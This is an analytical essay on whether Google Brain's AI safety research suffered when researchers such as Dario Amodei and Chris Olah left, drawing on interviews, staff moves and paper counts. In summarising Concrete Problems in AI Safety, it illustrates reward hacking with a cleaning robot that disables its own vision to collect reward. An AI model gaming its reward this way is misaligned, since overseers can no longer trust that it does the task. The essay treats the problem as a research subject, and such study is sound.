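# Did the departure of safety-minded researchers weaken Google's own AI safety research?

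## Who left Google Brain, and what it would mean for its safety research to be weaker

Google Brain was Google's in-house research group for deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies most current AI. Between 2016 and 2018, a handful of its safety-minded researchers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, moved to OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Both later helped found Anthropic, another competitor of Google. Google came to rely on DeepMind, a second laboratory it owned, for research on the dangers of very capable AI. The departures from Google Brain are one possible reason, but no study has tested that explanation directly.

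### The four laboratories

Google founded Google Brain in 2011, and the group had only about 30 people when Olah arrived as an intern. In a review of the group's work in 2017, Google (2018) described it as part of a wider company effort on AI, responsible for long-term research on making machines intelligent and for working with other teams at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to apply the results.

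Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and ran it separately from Google Brain until it merged the two in April 2023. DeepMind's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Catherine Olsson, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI before joining Google Brain, said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *PhD or programming?*, that the two labs collaborated a good deal but were separate in many ways. She said Google Brain did basic research across the whole range of uses for machine learning, without DeepMind's focus on general intelligence.

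OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. By July 2017 it had about 55 staff, according to Dario Amodei in an interview at its office (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Amodei thought OpenAI was much closer to DeepMind than to other institutions in both its research agenda and its concern with safety.

Amodei, Olah and several colleagues founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, which announced Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020 (OpenAI, 2020).

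### Narrow and broad senses of safety research

In the narrow sense, safety research means AGI safety research, which is technical work motivated by the risks from AI systems at least as capable as humans. A typical problem is how to teach a system what people want when nobody can write the goal down exactly.

In the broad sense, safety research includes AGI safety research and work on robustness, interpretability, fairness and misuse, whatever the researcher's motive. Robustness research is the study of how models handle unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which someone has altered or chosen to make the model err. Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs. In its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a network by identifying its parts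 and the algorithms they carry out.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for the broad sense of safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an old engineering problem that need not involve AGI. They argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes people who approach it from other directions. Their sample favours that conclusion, though, because they included mainly peer-reviewed papers and, as they acknowledge, much AGI safety work appears only as preprints or forum posts.

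Whether Google Brain's safety research became weaker can depend on how "safety research" is defined. If a laboratory lost everyone who works on AGI safety but doubled its robustness staff in the same year, it would have less safety research in the narrow sense and more in the broad sense. The new staff could not simply take over the old work. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that "AI safety" refers more to a community of people than to a field, and that its research agendas require very different skills.

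### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best sign of what Google Brain had to lose is a research agenda from June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). It covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of machine learning systems. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain: Amodei and Olah, the joint lead authors, and Dandelion Mané. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

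They sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective. The objective may be right but too expensive to check often, so that the system has to guess from a few checks. Or the objective may be right and the system may still do harm while it learns, or because it learned from poor data. From this they drew five problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary cleaning robot:

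- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
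- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The list spans the narrow and broad senses of safety. In an interview with Conn (2016, *Transcript*), Amodei said that the existing technical literature was scattered and tied to particular applications, while writers from outside machine learning, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, warned about machines smarter than humans. He wanted something in between, about systems that existed or would exist within a few years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, and that side effects and reward hacking had much less.

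Later critics found the scheme too neat. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for aspects of each that such frameworks miss. For Google Brain, the more important limit is that the original paper reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments, most of which researchers still had to run. Olah had worked to win support for the paper inside Google, and Amodei left within weeks of its release.

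### Moves between Google Brain and OpenAI

Researchers moved in both directions. The table covers people who worked on safety in the broad sense before or after their move. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and the first of these moves came in March 2016.

| Date | Person | Move | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Ian Goodfellow | Google Brain to OpenAI | Adversarial examples |
| About July 2016 | Dario Amodei | Google Brain to OpenAI | AGI safety |
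| By April 2017 | Ian Goodfellow | OpenAI to Google Brain | Adversarial examples |
| During 2017 | Tom Brown | OpenAI to Google Brain | Adversarial examples |
| Between early 2017 and September 2018 | Catherine Olsson | OpenAI to Google Brain | Adversarial examples |
| Between spring 2017 and spring 2019 | Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain to OpenAI | Theorem proving at Google, AGI safety at OpenAI |
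| 2018 | Chris Olah | Google Brain to OpenAI | Interpretability |

Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that the move to OpenAI was around July 2016, and OpenAI welcomed Amodei from Google Brain in a staff notice that summer. The year for Olah's move comes from Fortune, which reports that Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020.

Goodfellow left Google in March 2016 and spent a year at OpenAI, according to 9to5Google's *Apple ML exec that left over in-person work policy joining Alphabet’s DeepMind* (2022). He was back at Google Brain by 24 April 2017, when he wrote *Research at Google and ICLR 2017* for Google's research blog (Goodfellow, 2017).

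Brown worked at OpenAI, then Google, then OpenAI again before Anthropic existed. OpenAI's *Team update*, from about January 2017, records that Brown came from Grouper, a start-up, so OpenAI did not first hire Brown from Google. By December, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) were publishing from Google addresses. Their paper, *Adversarial Patch*, describes a printable sticker that makes an image classifier give whatever answer the attacker has chosen. Mané was one of the three Google researchers who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so at least one of them was still at the company eighteen months after that paper.

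Irving's departure date is the least certain. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), Irving spent two years at OpenAI. Irving (2019) presented OpenAI's safety work in *Safety at OpenAI* in April 2019, so the move there came at some point in the previous two years. The date matters less than Irving's work at Google Brain, which, according to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*, included co-leading a project on proving theorems with neural networks. Google Brain therefore lost someone who would soon lead safety research, but not an existing safety project.

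The exchange was close to even in headcount, but Google Brain lost people in AGI safety and interpretability and gained them in robustness. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a robustness contest in which defenders submit a program that tells birds from bicycles and attackers try to fool it with any picture that people find unambiguous. The program may decline to answer, but a single confident mistake defeats it, and the main prize goes to the first defence to survive 90 days. Five of the six authors were at Google Brain, including three who had come from OpenAI (Brown, Olsson and Goodfellow). The sixth, Christiano, was at OpenAI.

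Some of this robustness work was also motivated by AGI safety. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that nobody was likely to defeat a real system by nudging every pixel in an image, but called the problem a useful toy. It was worth studying because powerful future systems might also learn concepts that differ from the ones people intend. So Google Brain still had staff thinking about AGI safety in late 2018, even though someone counting papers by research topic would class theirs as robustness.

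### Three claims and the counterfactual behind each

The claim that the departures weakened Google's safety research can mean that Google Brain's own safety work became less substantial, that Google came to depend on DeepMind as a result, or that the field as a whole was worse off for the move. Any one of these can be true without the others. Each also depends on a judgement about what would have happened had the researchers stayed.

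The departures' effect on Google Brain's own work is the difference between what the group produced afterwards and what it would have produced if Amodei, Olah and Irving had stayed. Only the actual output is on record. Comparing the years before and after the departures is a poor substitute, because the whole field was expanding. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of safety papers a year had grown since 2016. Google Brain could therefore have published more safety research every year and still have produced less than it would have with the three researchers. The estimated loss also depends on what budget and management we assume Google Brain would have had. If Olah had stayed but never received a team, the loss is one researcher's output, but it is much larger if Google would have built a group around him.

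OpenAI gives some idea of what the researchers who left could have built at Google. In July 2017 its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. By April 2019 Irving divided its safety work into four parts, called Reflection, Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. Irving led Reflection and Olah led Clarity. But the team's growth is weak evidence of what would have happened at Google, because OpenAI had set out to build AGI and wanted a safety team to go with it.

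The claim about dependence on DeepMind requires a stronger assumption, that if these researchers had stayed, Google Brain would have grown an AGI safety group large enough for Google to need DeepMind's less. DeepMind had a safety team by mid-2017, and its researchers were already publishing with OpenAI's. Olah was still at Google Brain then, so DeepMind did not start its team to fill a gap that Olah left. The departures may still have removed a competitor to that team inside Google.

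Judging the effect on the whole field means comparing all the laboratories with how they would have been if Amodei and Olah had stayed at Google Brain. OpenAI would have lacked both of them, and Anthropic might not have existed. The comparison also has to count spillovers, the benefits that one organisation's research or training of staff brings to another. One came within a year of Amodei's move. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which behaviour was better. They trained a model on the answers to predict human preferences, and used its predictions as the reward for a learning agent. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. This was direct progress on scalable oversight, one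 of the five problems of 2016. Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI and three of their co-authors were at DeepMind, so Google owned a laboratory that shared in the work of a researcher Google Brain had just lost.

### Rival explanations

Thin safety research at Google Brain would not by itself show that the departures caused it. There are four other possible explanations, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

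The original group may simply have been very small. *Concrete Problems* had three authors at Google Brain, with no dedicated AGI safety team supporting them. In that case, we should find little AGI safety research from before mid-2016 as well as after. The departures could still have weakened the research, since losing two people from a group of three is a heavy loss, but such a small group would have had a limited amount of existing work to lose.

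Google's priorities may have left its safety research weak even if the researchers had stayed. Olsson described Google Brain as a place for basic research across all of machine learning, which suggests that a safety group focused on AGI would have fit poorly there. If so, those priorities partly caused the departures as well as any weakness in the research. It would be evidence for this explanation if Google didn't hire replacements when it had ample money to do so.

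DeepMind's safety team may have grown because DeepMind aimed to build AGI, regardless of who left Google Brain. Google would then have had less need for a second safety team in California, with or without Amodei and Olah. If so, the growth of DeepMind's team should not have changed noticeably after the departures of 2016 and 2018.

Finally, later events may have caused the damage. Google dismissed the two leaders of its AI ethics team in the winter of 2020 to 2021, and the 2023 merger ended Google Brain as a separate group. Harm from these events should appear from 2020 onwards, with harm from the dismissals mainly in fairness research. Harm from the earlier departures should begin in 2016 or 2018 and appear in the subjects the departing researchers worked on, especially Olah's kind of interpretability, but not in robustness, where Google Brain was gaining people.

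## What the people involved have said

Most of the testimony about these moves comes from Amodei and Olah, mostly after they founded Anthropic. They explain what drew them to OpenAI but say much less about what, if anything, was wrong with Google. Olsson, who was working at Google Brain in 2018, gives a partial view from inside Google in an interview.

If conditions at Google Brain pushed researchers out, the same conditions would probably have held back their work had they stayed. Their departures would then have hurt the group less than if OpenAI had drawn them away.

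### Why Amodei left in 2016

The earliest account is Amodei's July 2017 interview with Wiblin, a year after he moved from Google to OpenAI. Asked how he came to work at OpenAI, Amodei said it had a number of very talented researchers and was a good environment for thinking about safety alongside AI research already under way. He mentioned no grievance against Google in that answer.

Amodei said that a large fraction of his new colleagues thought in terms of eventually building AGI. A significant fraction, he said, were interested in safety work or at least supported it, though they disagreed about how much anyone could usefully do so early. The move put him in the same organisation as Schulman and Christiano, his outside collaborators on *Concrete Problems*. Christiano was still the only other member of his safety team.

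Amodei's comparison of OpenAI and DeepMind with other institutions bears on Google Brain only indirectly. He said the two were probably set apart by their focus on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and added that both had safety teams. He did not name Google Brain in that passage, though a listener who knew he had worked there could infer that it had no such team. The difference he described was mainly one of research agenda. He also did not say there whether he had ever asked Google for a safety team, or whether his leaving had changed anything.

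Amodei had a reason to make OpenAI sound attractive, because he was recruiting for its safety team and Wiblin's organisation, 80,000 Hours, gives career advice. But he had little to gain from criticising Google, since his team was working closely with DeepMind.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima (2026), report that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, tried and failed to recruit Amodei for the founding team in 2015. Brockman was a friend of Amodei's sister Daniela and often visited the San Francisco house where the siblings lived. In early 2016, while Amodei was still at Google, he and Brockman argued there about the right way to build AI. By the middle of the year Amodei had joined OpenAI, impressed by the talent it had gathered, which matches the first reason he gave in 2017.

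For Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Alex Kantrowitz conducted more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. He writes that Amodei considered joining OpenAI at the start but was unsure about such a new organisation and chose Google Brain. Amodei reconsidered after ten months "stuck in large-company morass". This is the clearest suggestion that something at Google pushed him out, but the phrase is Kantrowitz's and he does not explain it. It could refer to slow approvals or internal politics unrelated to safety. Kantrowitz also writes that Amodei became interested in safety while at Google, and Amodei finished *Concrete Problems* during those ten months, so the company had not stopped him from working on safety.

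There is better evidence that OpenAI attracted Amodei than that Google drove him away. OpenAI was trying to recruit him before he chose Google Brain, and two accounts published nearly nine years apart both give the quality of OpenAI's researchers as a reason for his move. Frustration with Google may have helped change his mind.

### Winning support for *Concrete Problems*

The fullest account of the atmosphere at Google Brain comes from *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among Anthropic's co-founders. It took place at least seven years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out, since one of them recalls a White House visit in 2023. Dario Amodei joked that he had started the paper to put off another project at Google.

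The next speaker, evidently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". He said that many people did not take safety seriously then. The plan was to collect problems that researchers would accept as reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible co-authors at different institutions. Olah spent a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publication. He no longer thinks the paper picked the right problems, but he values it as an effort to build consensus that there was something real and worth taking seriously.

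The paper's six authors came from four institutions, which supports part of this account. Olah's memory is the only source for the 20 conversations. He did not say how many of the 20 people agreed, what the doubters objected to, or whether Google would have blocked the paper without their support. The effort suggests that safety was an awkward subject at Google Brain, but the paper came out with three Google researchers among its authors, so the resistance cannot have been very strong.

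Other co-founders blamed the whole field for the awkwardness. One, who came to AI from physics, had the impression that the "AI winter", a period when the field's promises failed and its funding dried up, had left researchers afraid of ambitious ideas. This co-founder imagined that safety had been hard to discuss because worrying about powerful AI meant believing it was possible. Another remembered that there were things nobody could say in 2014, and thought industrial laboratories had copied this caution from universities and kept it until about 2022. If they are right, Google Brain was fairly typical of its time, and researchers who wanted a more welcoming place had very few options.

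Olah's account also raises the possibility that losing people who argued for safety work hurt Google Brain more than losing people who wrote papers on it. The list of open problems was public, so Google could still use it after Amodei left. Support among colleagues is harder to keep, because new staff and managers arrive who have not heard the case for the work. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team, similarly argued in the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris that people who care about safety can influence an organisation by being there and talking to others, even if they have no authority over its decisions. Olsson, who took part in the same interview, was sceptical that simply being nearby and caring would have any particular effect. She said that people who wanted to change an organisation needed a concrete plan, and recommended that they learn how organisations make safe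 or unsafe decisions and then get into a position of power.

Amodei and Olah meet part of Olsson's standard, since they had a concrete plan at Google and carried it out. But Olah did the persuading, and he stayed for two more years. If Google Brain lost its advocates, it lost most of their influence in 2018, not 2016.

The power to hire probably mattered more than persuasion. According to Ziegler, Amodei's team at OpenAI grew from two people in July 2017 to about six by November 2018, with a couple more due to join. Ziegler thought the team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least the next six months if OpenAI had not hired him. Twenty sympathetic colleagues at Google Brain, each busy with other research, were no substitute for such a team.

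### Why Olah left in 2018

Olah explained his move in August 2021, about three years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. After a few years at Google, he had a strong and, in his word, idiosyncratic vision of how to do interpretability research, and he wanted to build a group around it. He was also interested in open-notebook science, in which researchers share their work publicly as they do it. He said that his manager and Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, were "incredibly supportive", and that after long conversations they all agreed Google probably wasn't the best place for his plan. He went to OpenAI and founded its Clarity team.

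Olah's account is the most direct evidence on whether Google could have kept his research. By his account, nobody forced him out, but he doesn't describe an offer to build the group at Google or explain why Google was the wrong place. Google may have been unwilling to give him staff, in which case it lost little more than his own work. Or, as a large company, it may not have wanted its researchers to publish unfinished work. In that case, Google could have had a full interpretability group that shared its results later.

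Olah also remembered Google Brain as a friendly group in which few people shared his interests. He said that when he started, very few researchers anywhere were trying to work out what happens inside neural networks. In 2015 he dropped his other projects to join Alex Mordvintsev's work on DeepDream, which alters a picture to make the neurons in one layer of a network respond more strongly. This fills the picture with dog-like creatures and psychedelic colours. People were excited for a month or two, but Olah felt the attention did little to advance the research, partly because he and his colleagues did not yet understand what they had found. He also tried to talk to colleagues about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took an early interest in the dangers of AI, but he thought he just confused them.

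Olah had personal reasons to speak kindly of Google. Dean had brought him into the company without a university degree by offering him an internship, which lasted two years. Olah had also recently helped to start another laboratory and would go on meeting former colleagues, so he could have left out a refusal out of politeness. But he volunteered that everyone agreed Google was not the best place, which is not especially flattering to Google and fits what Olsson said at the time.

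### Google Brain's safety work in late 2018

In the interview published in November 2018, Wiblin asked Olsson what safety work there was at Google Brain. She said there was "really not much happening" if AI safety meant the work of people who used that label, but a good deal if it meant work that gave people more control over what AI systems do and more assurance about the results. She named interpretability research by Olah and by another Google group, People + AI Research. She also named work on adversarial examples, privacy, security and fairness, and attempts by the music and art teams to learn from human preferences.

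Olsson worked on Goodfellow's team, which studied adversarial machine learning, and mentioned eight to ten colleagues working on similar problems. That made the group slightly larger than OpenAI's safety team at the time, although it also worked on techniques not directly related to safety. She spent perhaps a fifth of her time on policy and outreach, including discussions within Google about how to apply its security and privacy principles. So someone at Google Brain was still making a case for safety, in the broad sense, to the rest of the company.

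Olsson had reasons to speak well of Google. She was an employee speaking in public, she had chosen to move there from OpenAI, and she wanted listeners to consider jobs outside teams with "safety" in their name. These reasons make her admission that few people at Google Brain used the label more credible. But her account is limited evidence of the departures' effect, because Olah had only just announced his move to OpenAI and she still counted his research among Google's. She called that research fantastic but did not say in that answer who would continue it.

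### Hindsight and the founders' interests

Later accounts make the moves look more like a single plan than they probably were. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei described the founders as having done safety research together at several organisations, including Google Brain, before leaving OpenAI to make what she called a focused research bet. The Amodeis had an interest in presenting the history this way, because they were running a year-old company and used part of the interview to discuss its job openings. But Dario Amodei left Google in 2016 while Olah stayed, and Brown joined Google the following year.

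Friendship connected some of the moves. Olah met Amodei at 19, and they sat side by side at Google Brain. In *Building Anthropic*, one co-founder recalls that another's goal was "to get Tom to come back", apparently a reference to Brown's return to OpenAI from Google. If Amodei's presence at OpenAI helped attract people from Google Brain, Google may have lost other researchers because he left in 2016. Olah, though, did not mention Amodei when he explained his own move in 2021.

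The founders' well-known quarrel is with OpenAI, but their interests could still distort their picture of Google in either direction. Anthropic sells itself on safety, so it benefits if its founders seem to have cared about safety before anyone else did. This could lead them to exaggerate how little their colleagues at Google Brain cared. But according to Big Technology, Google had invested $3 billion in Anthropic by July 2025, which gives the founders a reason to play down any old complaints about Google.

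Amodei's July 2017 interview is the account least affected by hindsight, but it shows how much a speaker can leave out. He described OpenAI warmly. According to the To Vima article, OpenAI dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff that year, to Amodei's horror, and by the autumn he was considering quitting over an idea to sell AGI to governments. A current employee was unlikely to discuss trouble at OpenAI in a public interview. The lack of complaints about Google in the same interview is similarly weak evidence that he had none.

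None of these accounts explains why Irving moved to OpenAI, or why Goodfellow did in March 2016. Only Olah describes his conversation with Dean, who would know whether Google considered giving Olah a group. Goodfellow could say whether colleagues felt the loss of Amodei and Olah or took up their work, as could Been Kim and Justin Gilmer, who worked at Google Brain on interpretability and adversarial examples respectively. Nobody in these accounts says the departures hurt Google Brain's research, but only Olsson was still working there when she spoke.

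## Counts of safety papers from Google Brain, DeepMind and their rivals

Published papers are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or loyalties. If the departures weakened Google Brain's safety research, the group's output of safety papers might have fallen behind that of DeepMind and OpenAI. Two collections from the period, a series of yearly reviews for donors and a bibliographic database covering 2016 to 2020, allow a rough check. Neither was compiled to measure Google Brain's output, and the group's total depends heavily on which papers count as safety research.

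### Yearly reviews for donors

From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous reviewer with a background in institutional investment published an annual survey of AI safety research. The reviewer aimed to compare each organisation's output with its spending, so that donors could decide where to give. Each survey covered roughly December to the following November. The reviewer read and summarised the papers and considered whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written them anyway. The reviewer gave little weight to work on algorithmic bias, driverless cars and unemployment unless it had a direct bearing on AGI.

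The table shows how many works the reviewer summarised under each laboratory's heading. It includes blog posts and policy documents but leaves out papers led by other organisations.

| Year | Google Brain | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No entry; *Concrete Problems* appears under "other papers" | No entry | Brief entry without a list of papers |
| 2017 | No entry | No entry; some papers appear under related work | No entry; some work appears under related work |
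| 2018 | 3, all on adversarial examples | 8, mainly on test environments, side effects and learning from human feedback | 5, mainly on supervising AI systems stronger than their supervisors |
| 2019 | No entry | 6, half of them on the incentives of AI agents | 4, on alignment, social science and regulation |
| 2020 | No entry | 4, on side effects, reward tampering and human values | 6, including the paper on the language model GPT-3 |

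The 2016 review called *Concrete Problems* arguably the best paper of the year. It described the paper as a collaboration between Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and Christiano, with no real link to any organisation under review. But its short entry on OpenAI gave the same paper as an example of OpenAI's good work. This had some basis, because Schulman was at OpenAI when the paper came out and Amodei had joined by the time of the review. A donor reading the OpenAI entry six months after the paper's publication could have credited Google Brain's best-known safety paper to a competitor.

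In 2017 the review had no entry for any of the three laboratories, and it discussed no new safety paper from Google Brain. The reviewer's favourite paper that year was possibly the one by OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences. The reviewer was also pleased to find about 95 papers that addressed the problems in *Concrete Problems*.

Google Brain's only entry, in 2018, listed a summary of a contest between attacks and defences (Kurakin and colleagues), the announcement of the bird-and-bicycle contest (Brown and Olsson), and a paper on which attacks the field ought to study (Gilmer and colleagues). The reviewer thought the last two were pushing robustness research towards problems more like those AGI would raise. The reviewer used the phrase "an excellent paper" for two OpenAI papers and one DeepMind paper that year, but for none of Google Brain's three.

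The entry is weak evidence that Google Brain did more safety research in 2018 than before, because the reviewer had read more widely that year and added several groups. DeepMind also received its first entry. The list of three Google Brain papers is also incomplete. It leaves out *Adversarial Patch*, the sticker paper by Brown, Mané and colleagues, which came out in December 2017, within the period the review tried to cover.

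If a departure explains the missing entries of 2019 and 2020, Brown's is a more likely cause than Olah's move to OpenAI in 2018. The three works of 2018 were all on adversarial examples, and Brown had co-written one of them, while Olah worked on interpretability. By 2020 Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper in OpenAI's list.

The reviewer's priorities could also explain the missing entries. The reviews concentrated on research that would help donors choose where to give, and the reviewer pointed out in 2018 that donors could not usefully give money to a part of Google. The same was true of DeepMind, but it kept its entry, probably because it had a team with "safety" in its name. A laboratory without such a team appeared only if the reviewer noticed its individual papers. The 2019 review mentioned Google Brain only as the employer of someone who co-wrote an article on careers in information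 security.

The counts for DeepMind and OpenAI show why these totals are weak evidence. DeepMind's total halved between 2018 and 2020, but the 2018 list included a description of the safeguards on a system for cooling data centres and a set of psychology tests for AI agents. OpenAI's total rose to six in 2020, but that included the GPT-3 paper and another on how performance improves as models grow, which the reviewer labelled as capabilities research. Without those two, OpenAI's total for 2020 would be four, the same as DeepMind's.

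### How much one researcher could change a total

These lists are so short that one researcher's move between laboratories can visibly change them. Tom Everitt, a safety researcher, had moved from the Australian National University to DeepMind by the end of 2018, and was the first author of three of DeepMind's six works in the 2019 review.

OpenAI's list for 2018 was just as concentrated. One of its five items was the company's charter, and each of the other four had Amodei or Christiano as an author. Three of those four had at least one author who had left Google Brain. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei described how to train a system on tasks that people cannot easily judge, by splitting them into simpler ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, on the theory that exposing a lie is easier than maintaining one. Amodei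 and Danny Hernandez measured how fast the computing power used in the largest AI projects was growing.

If Amodei and Irving had stayed at Google Brain and done the same work there, the group's total for 2018 would have been six papers instead of three. Two of the six would have been on AGI safety, a subject none of the actual three covered. This is the most concrete estimate of the loss that the counts provide, but it is probably too high. Both AGI safety papers grew out of Christiano's research on using weak but trusted judges to supervise stronger systems, and Christiano was at OpenAI. Irving had been working on theorem proving at Google and might have continued.

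### A database that left Google Brain off its list

In 2020 two compilers released a more systematic database of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. It held about 930 items. About 360 were papers, books and reports from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with an explicit interest in the subject, a category the compilers tried to cover almost completely. The rest were older works, blog posts and research from elsewhere, which they collected less thoroughly.

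The compilers counted only works that were written for researchers, had substantial content about safety, and were motivated by the safety of transformative AI. They excluded anything its authors would probably have written without that concern. They chose this test because far too many papers are relevant to safety to include them all. They cited adversarial examples as a topic they could not include in full, because most papers on it had other motives.

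The compilers did not require a paper to mention transformative AI, because they wanted to find researchers at institutions where colleagues would think the subject too strange to put in print. Google Brain may have been such a place in 2016, judging by Olah's long campaign for *Concrete Problems*. But when a paper doesn't state its motive, someone has to guess it, and the name of the laboratory is an obvious clue.

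The compilers' list of 17 "safety organisations" included DeepMind, OpenAI, university centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, and several small nonprofits, but not Google Brain. The compilers asked the listed organisations for their papers, and almost all replied. They found other papers mainly through existing reviews and bibliographies, and filed those with no link to a listed organisation under a single label. The database therefore gives no total for Google Brain.

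The counts are also a poor basis for inferring trends. Technical safety papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while the total across all organisations fell only from 92 to 82. Papers from everyone else therefore rose from 19 to 32, or by about two-thirds. Any qualifying paper that Google Brain wrote alone would be in this last group, but the compilers' coverage of the group was too patchy to show whether the rise was real.

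The compilers considered several explanations for the fall. The pandemic might have slowed research, although papers on AI policy and strategy did not show the same drop. Recent papers were harder to find, because researchers had not yet reported them to their employers and reviews had not yet cited them. Researchers may also have moved some work to blog posts, and counting those would have turned the fall into a rise. Output fell at DeepMind, OpenAI and the largest university groups at the same time, which suggested a common cause or a fault in the data. The compilers could not explain the fall, so they decided not to examine how any single organisation's output had changed over time.

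That caution applies even more to Google Brain, whose papers they had never tried to collect in full. A year-by-year series would also have a problem with dates, because the database dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. A paper could therefore move from one year to another without any new research.

### Steinhardt's objection

Jacob Steinhardt, the *Concrete Problems* co-author who had been at Stanford, objected that the database favoured organisations already known for safety. He cited two robustness papers with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more reliable, which had co-authors at DeepMind. But it left out a test of how classifiers cope with corrupted images, which had no DeepMind co-author and about four times as many citations. He saw the same pattern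 in research on verification, which tries to prove that a network will behave correctly for a range of inputs. The database included DeepMind's papers but not work by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen in an academic group, although some of the DeepMind papers built on Wong's.

The compiler who answered Steinhardt accepted part of his criticism, agreeing that the collection leaned towards safety organisations because those organisations could supply lists of papers. He added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, since he thought people would have written them even if nobody cared about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that about half of DeepMind's papers would then have to go too, and the compiler agreed that he would drop most of them.

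A consistent test of motive would therefore have removed much of DeepMind's apparent lead over laboratories without a safety team. It would also have narrowed the gap between DeepMind and Google Brain, though without adding to Google Brain's total.

Steinhardt also questioned the test itself, arguing that judging motive encourages people to rely on an organisation's branding. If researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, had done verification work that academics ignored, he expected that the database would have accepted it. Wong's work had persuaded many academics to take up the same problem, an outcome that seemed to him strictly better, but it failed the test. He proposed admitting early papers that had opened up a useful line of research, including the first ones on adversarial examples by Christian Szegedy and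 Goodfellow.

The compiler liked the idea but could not apply it. He was not a specialist, the database was a side project, and he would need expert help to decide which papers were influential. He conceded that he more easily recognised papers that spelled out a connection to transformative AI, and said he would rather leave out all doubtful cases.

The outcome matters for Google Brain because its researchers had helped start the study of adversarial examples. The group would have counted as an early contributor to safety research under Steinhardt's proposal, but under the compilers' test it had done almost none.

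### Google Brain's 2018 papers under three rules

The output of a single year shows how far the choice of rule can move the answer.

| Rule | Google Brain's total for 2018 |
|---|---|
| The donor review's selection | 3 |
| The database's test of motive | 0 or 1 |
| All interpretability and robustness research | At least 7 |

The strict figure comes from applying the database's test to the review's three works. The contest summary fails because researchers were already holding such contests for security reasons. Gilmer's paper probably fails too, since it was mainly about realistic attackers. The bird-and-bicycle contest may pass, because Olsson, one of its organisers, connected some of the group's robustness work with AGI safety, and Christiano co-wrote the paper that set out the contest.

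Even if that paper passed, Google Brain would get no credit for it in the database's own totals. The compilers divided each paper equally among the safety organisations associated with it, and Google Brain was not on their list. OpenAI would therefore get credit for the whole paper, even though Christiano was the only author from there.

The broad figure includes all three works and four other well-known papers. Two were by groups that included Been Kim of Google Brain. One tested whether a classifier relies on a concept that people can name, such as stripes, and the other, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a popular way of explaining a classifier's decisions. *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer and colleagues, studied adversarial examples in a simple artificial setting. Olah and colleagues wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* before he moved to OpenAI. Seven is a minimum,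 and including fairness and privacy papers would raise it. A paper's year can also depend on whether the preprint or conference date is used, since Kim's paper on concepts first appeared as a preprint in November 2017 and reached a conference in 2018.

The choice of counting rule affects how the departures show up, as well as the total. Olah's paper appears only in the broad count, where it is one of at least seven. If Google Brain had replaced it the next year with another robustness paper, that count would have stayed the same even though the group had lost the line of research Olah had wanted to build a team around. The review's selection and the strict test would also have shown no loss, because neither included any interpretability work from Google Brain.

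### Research and influence that leave no papers

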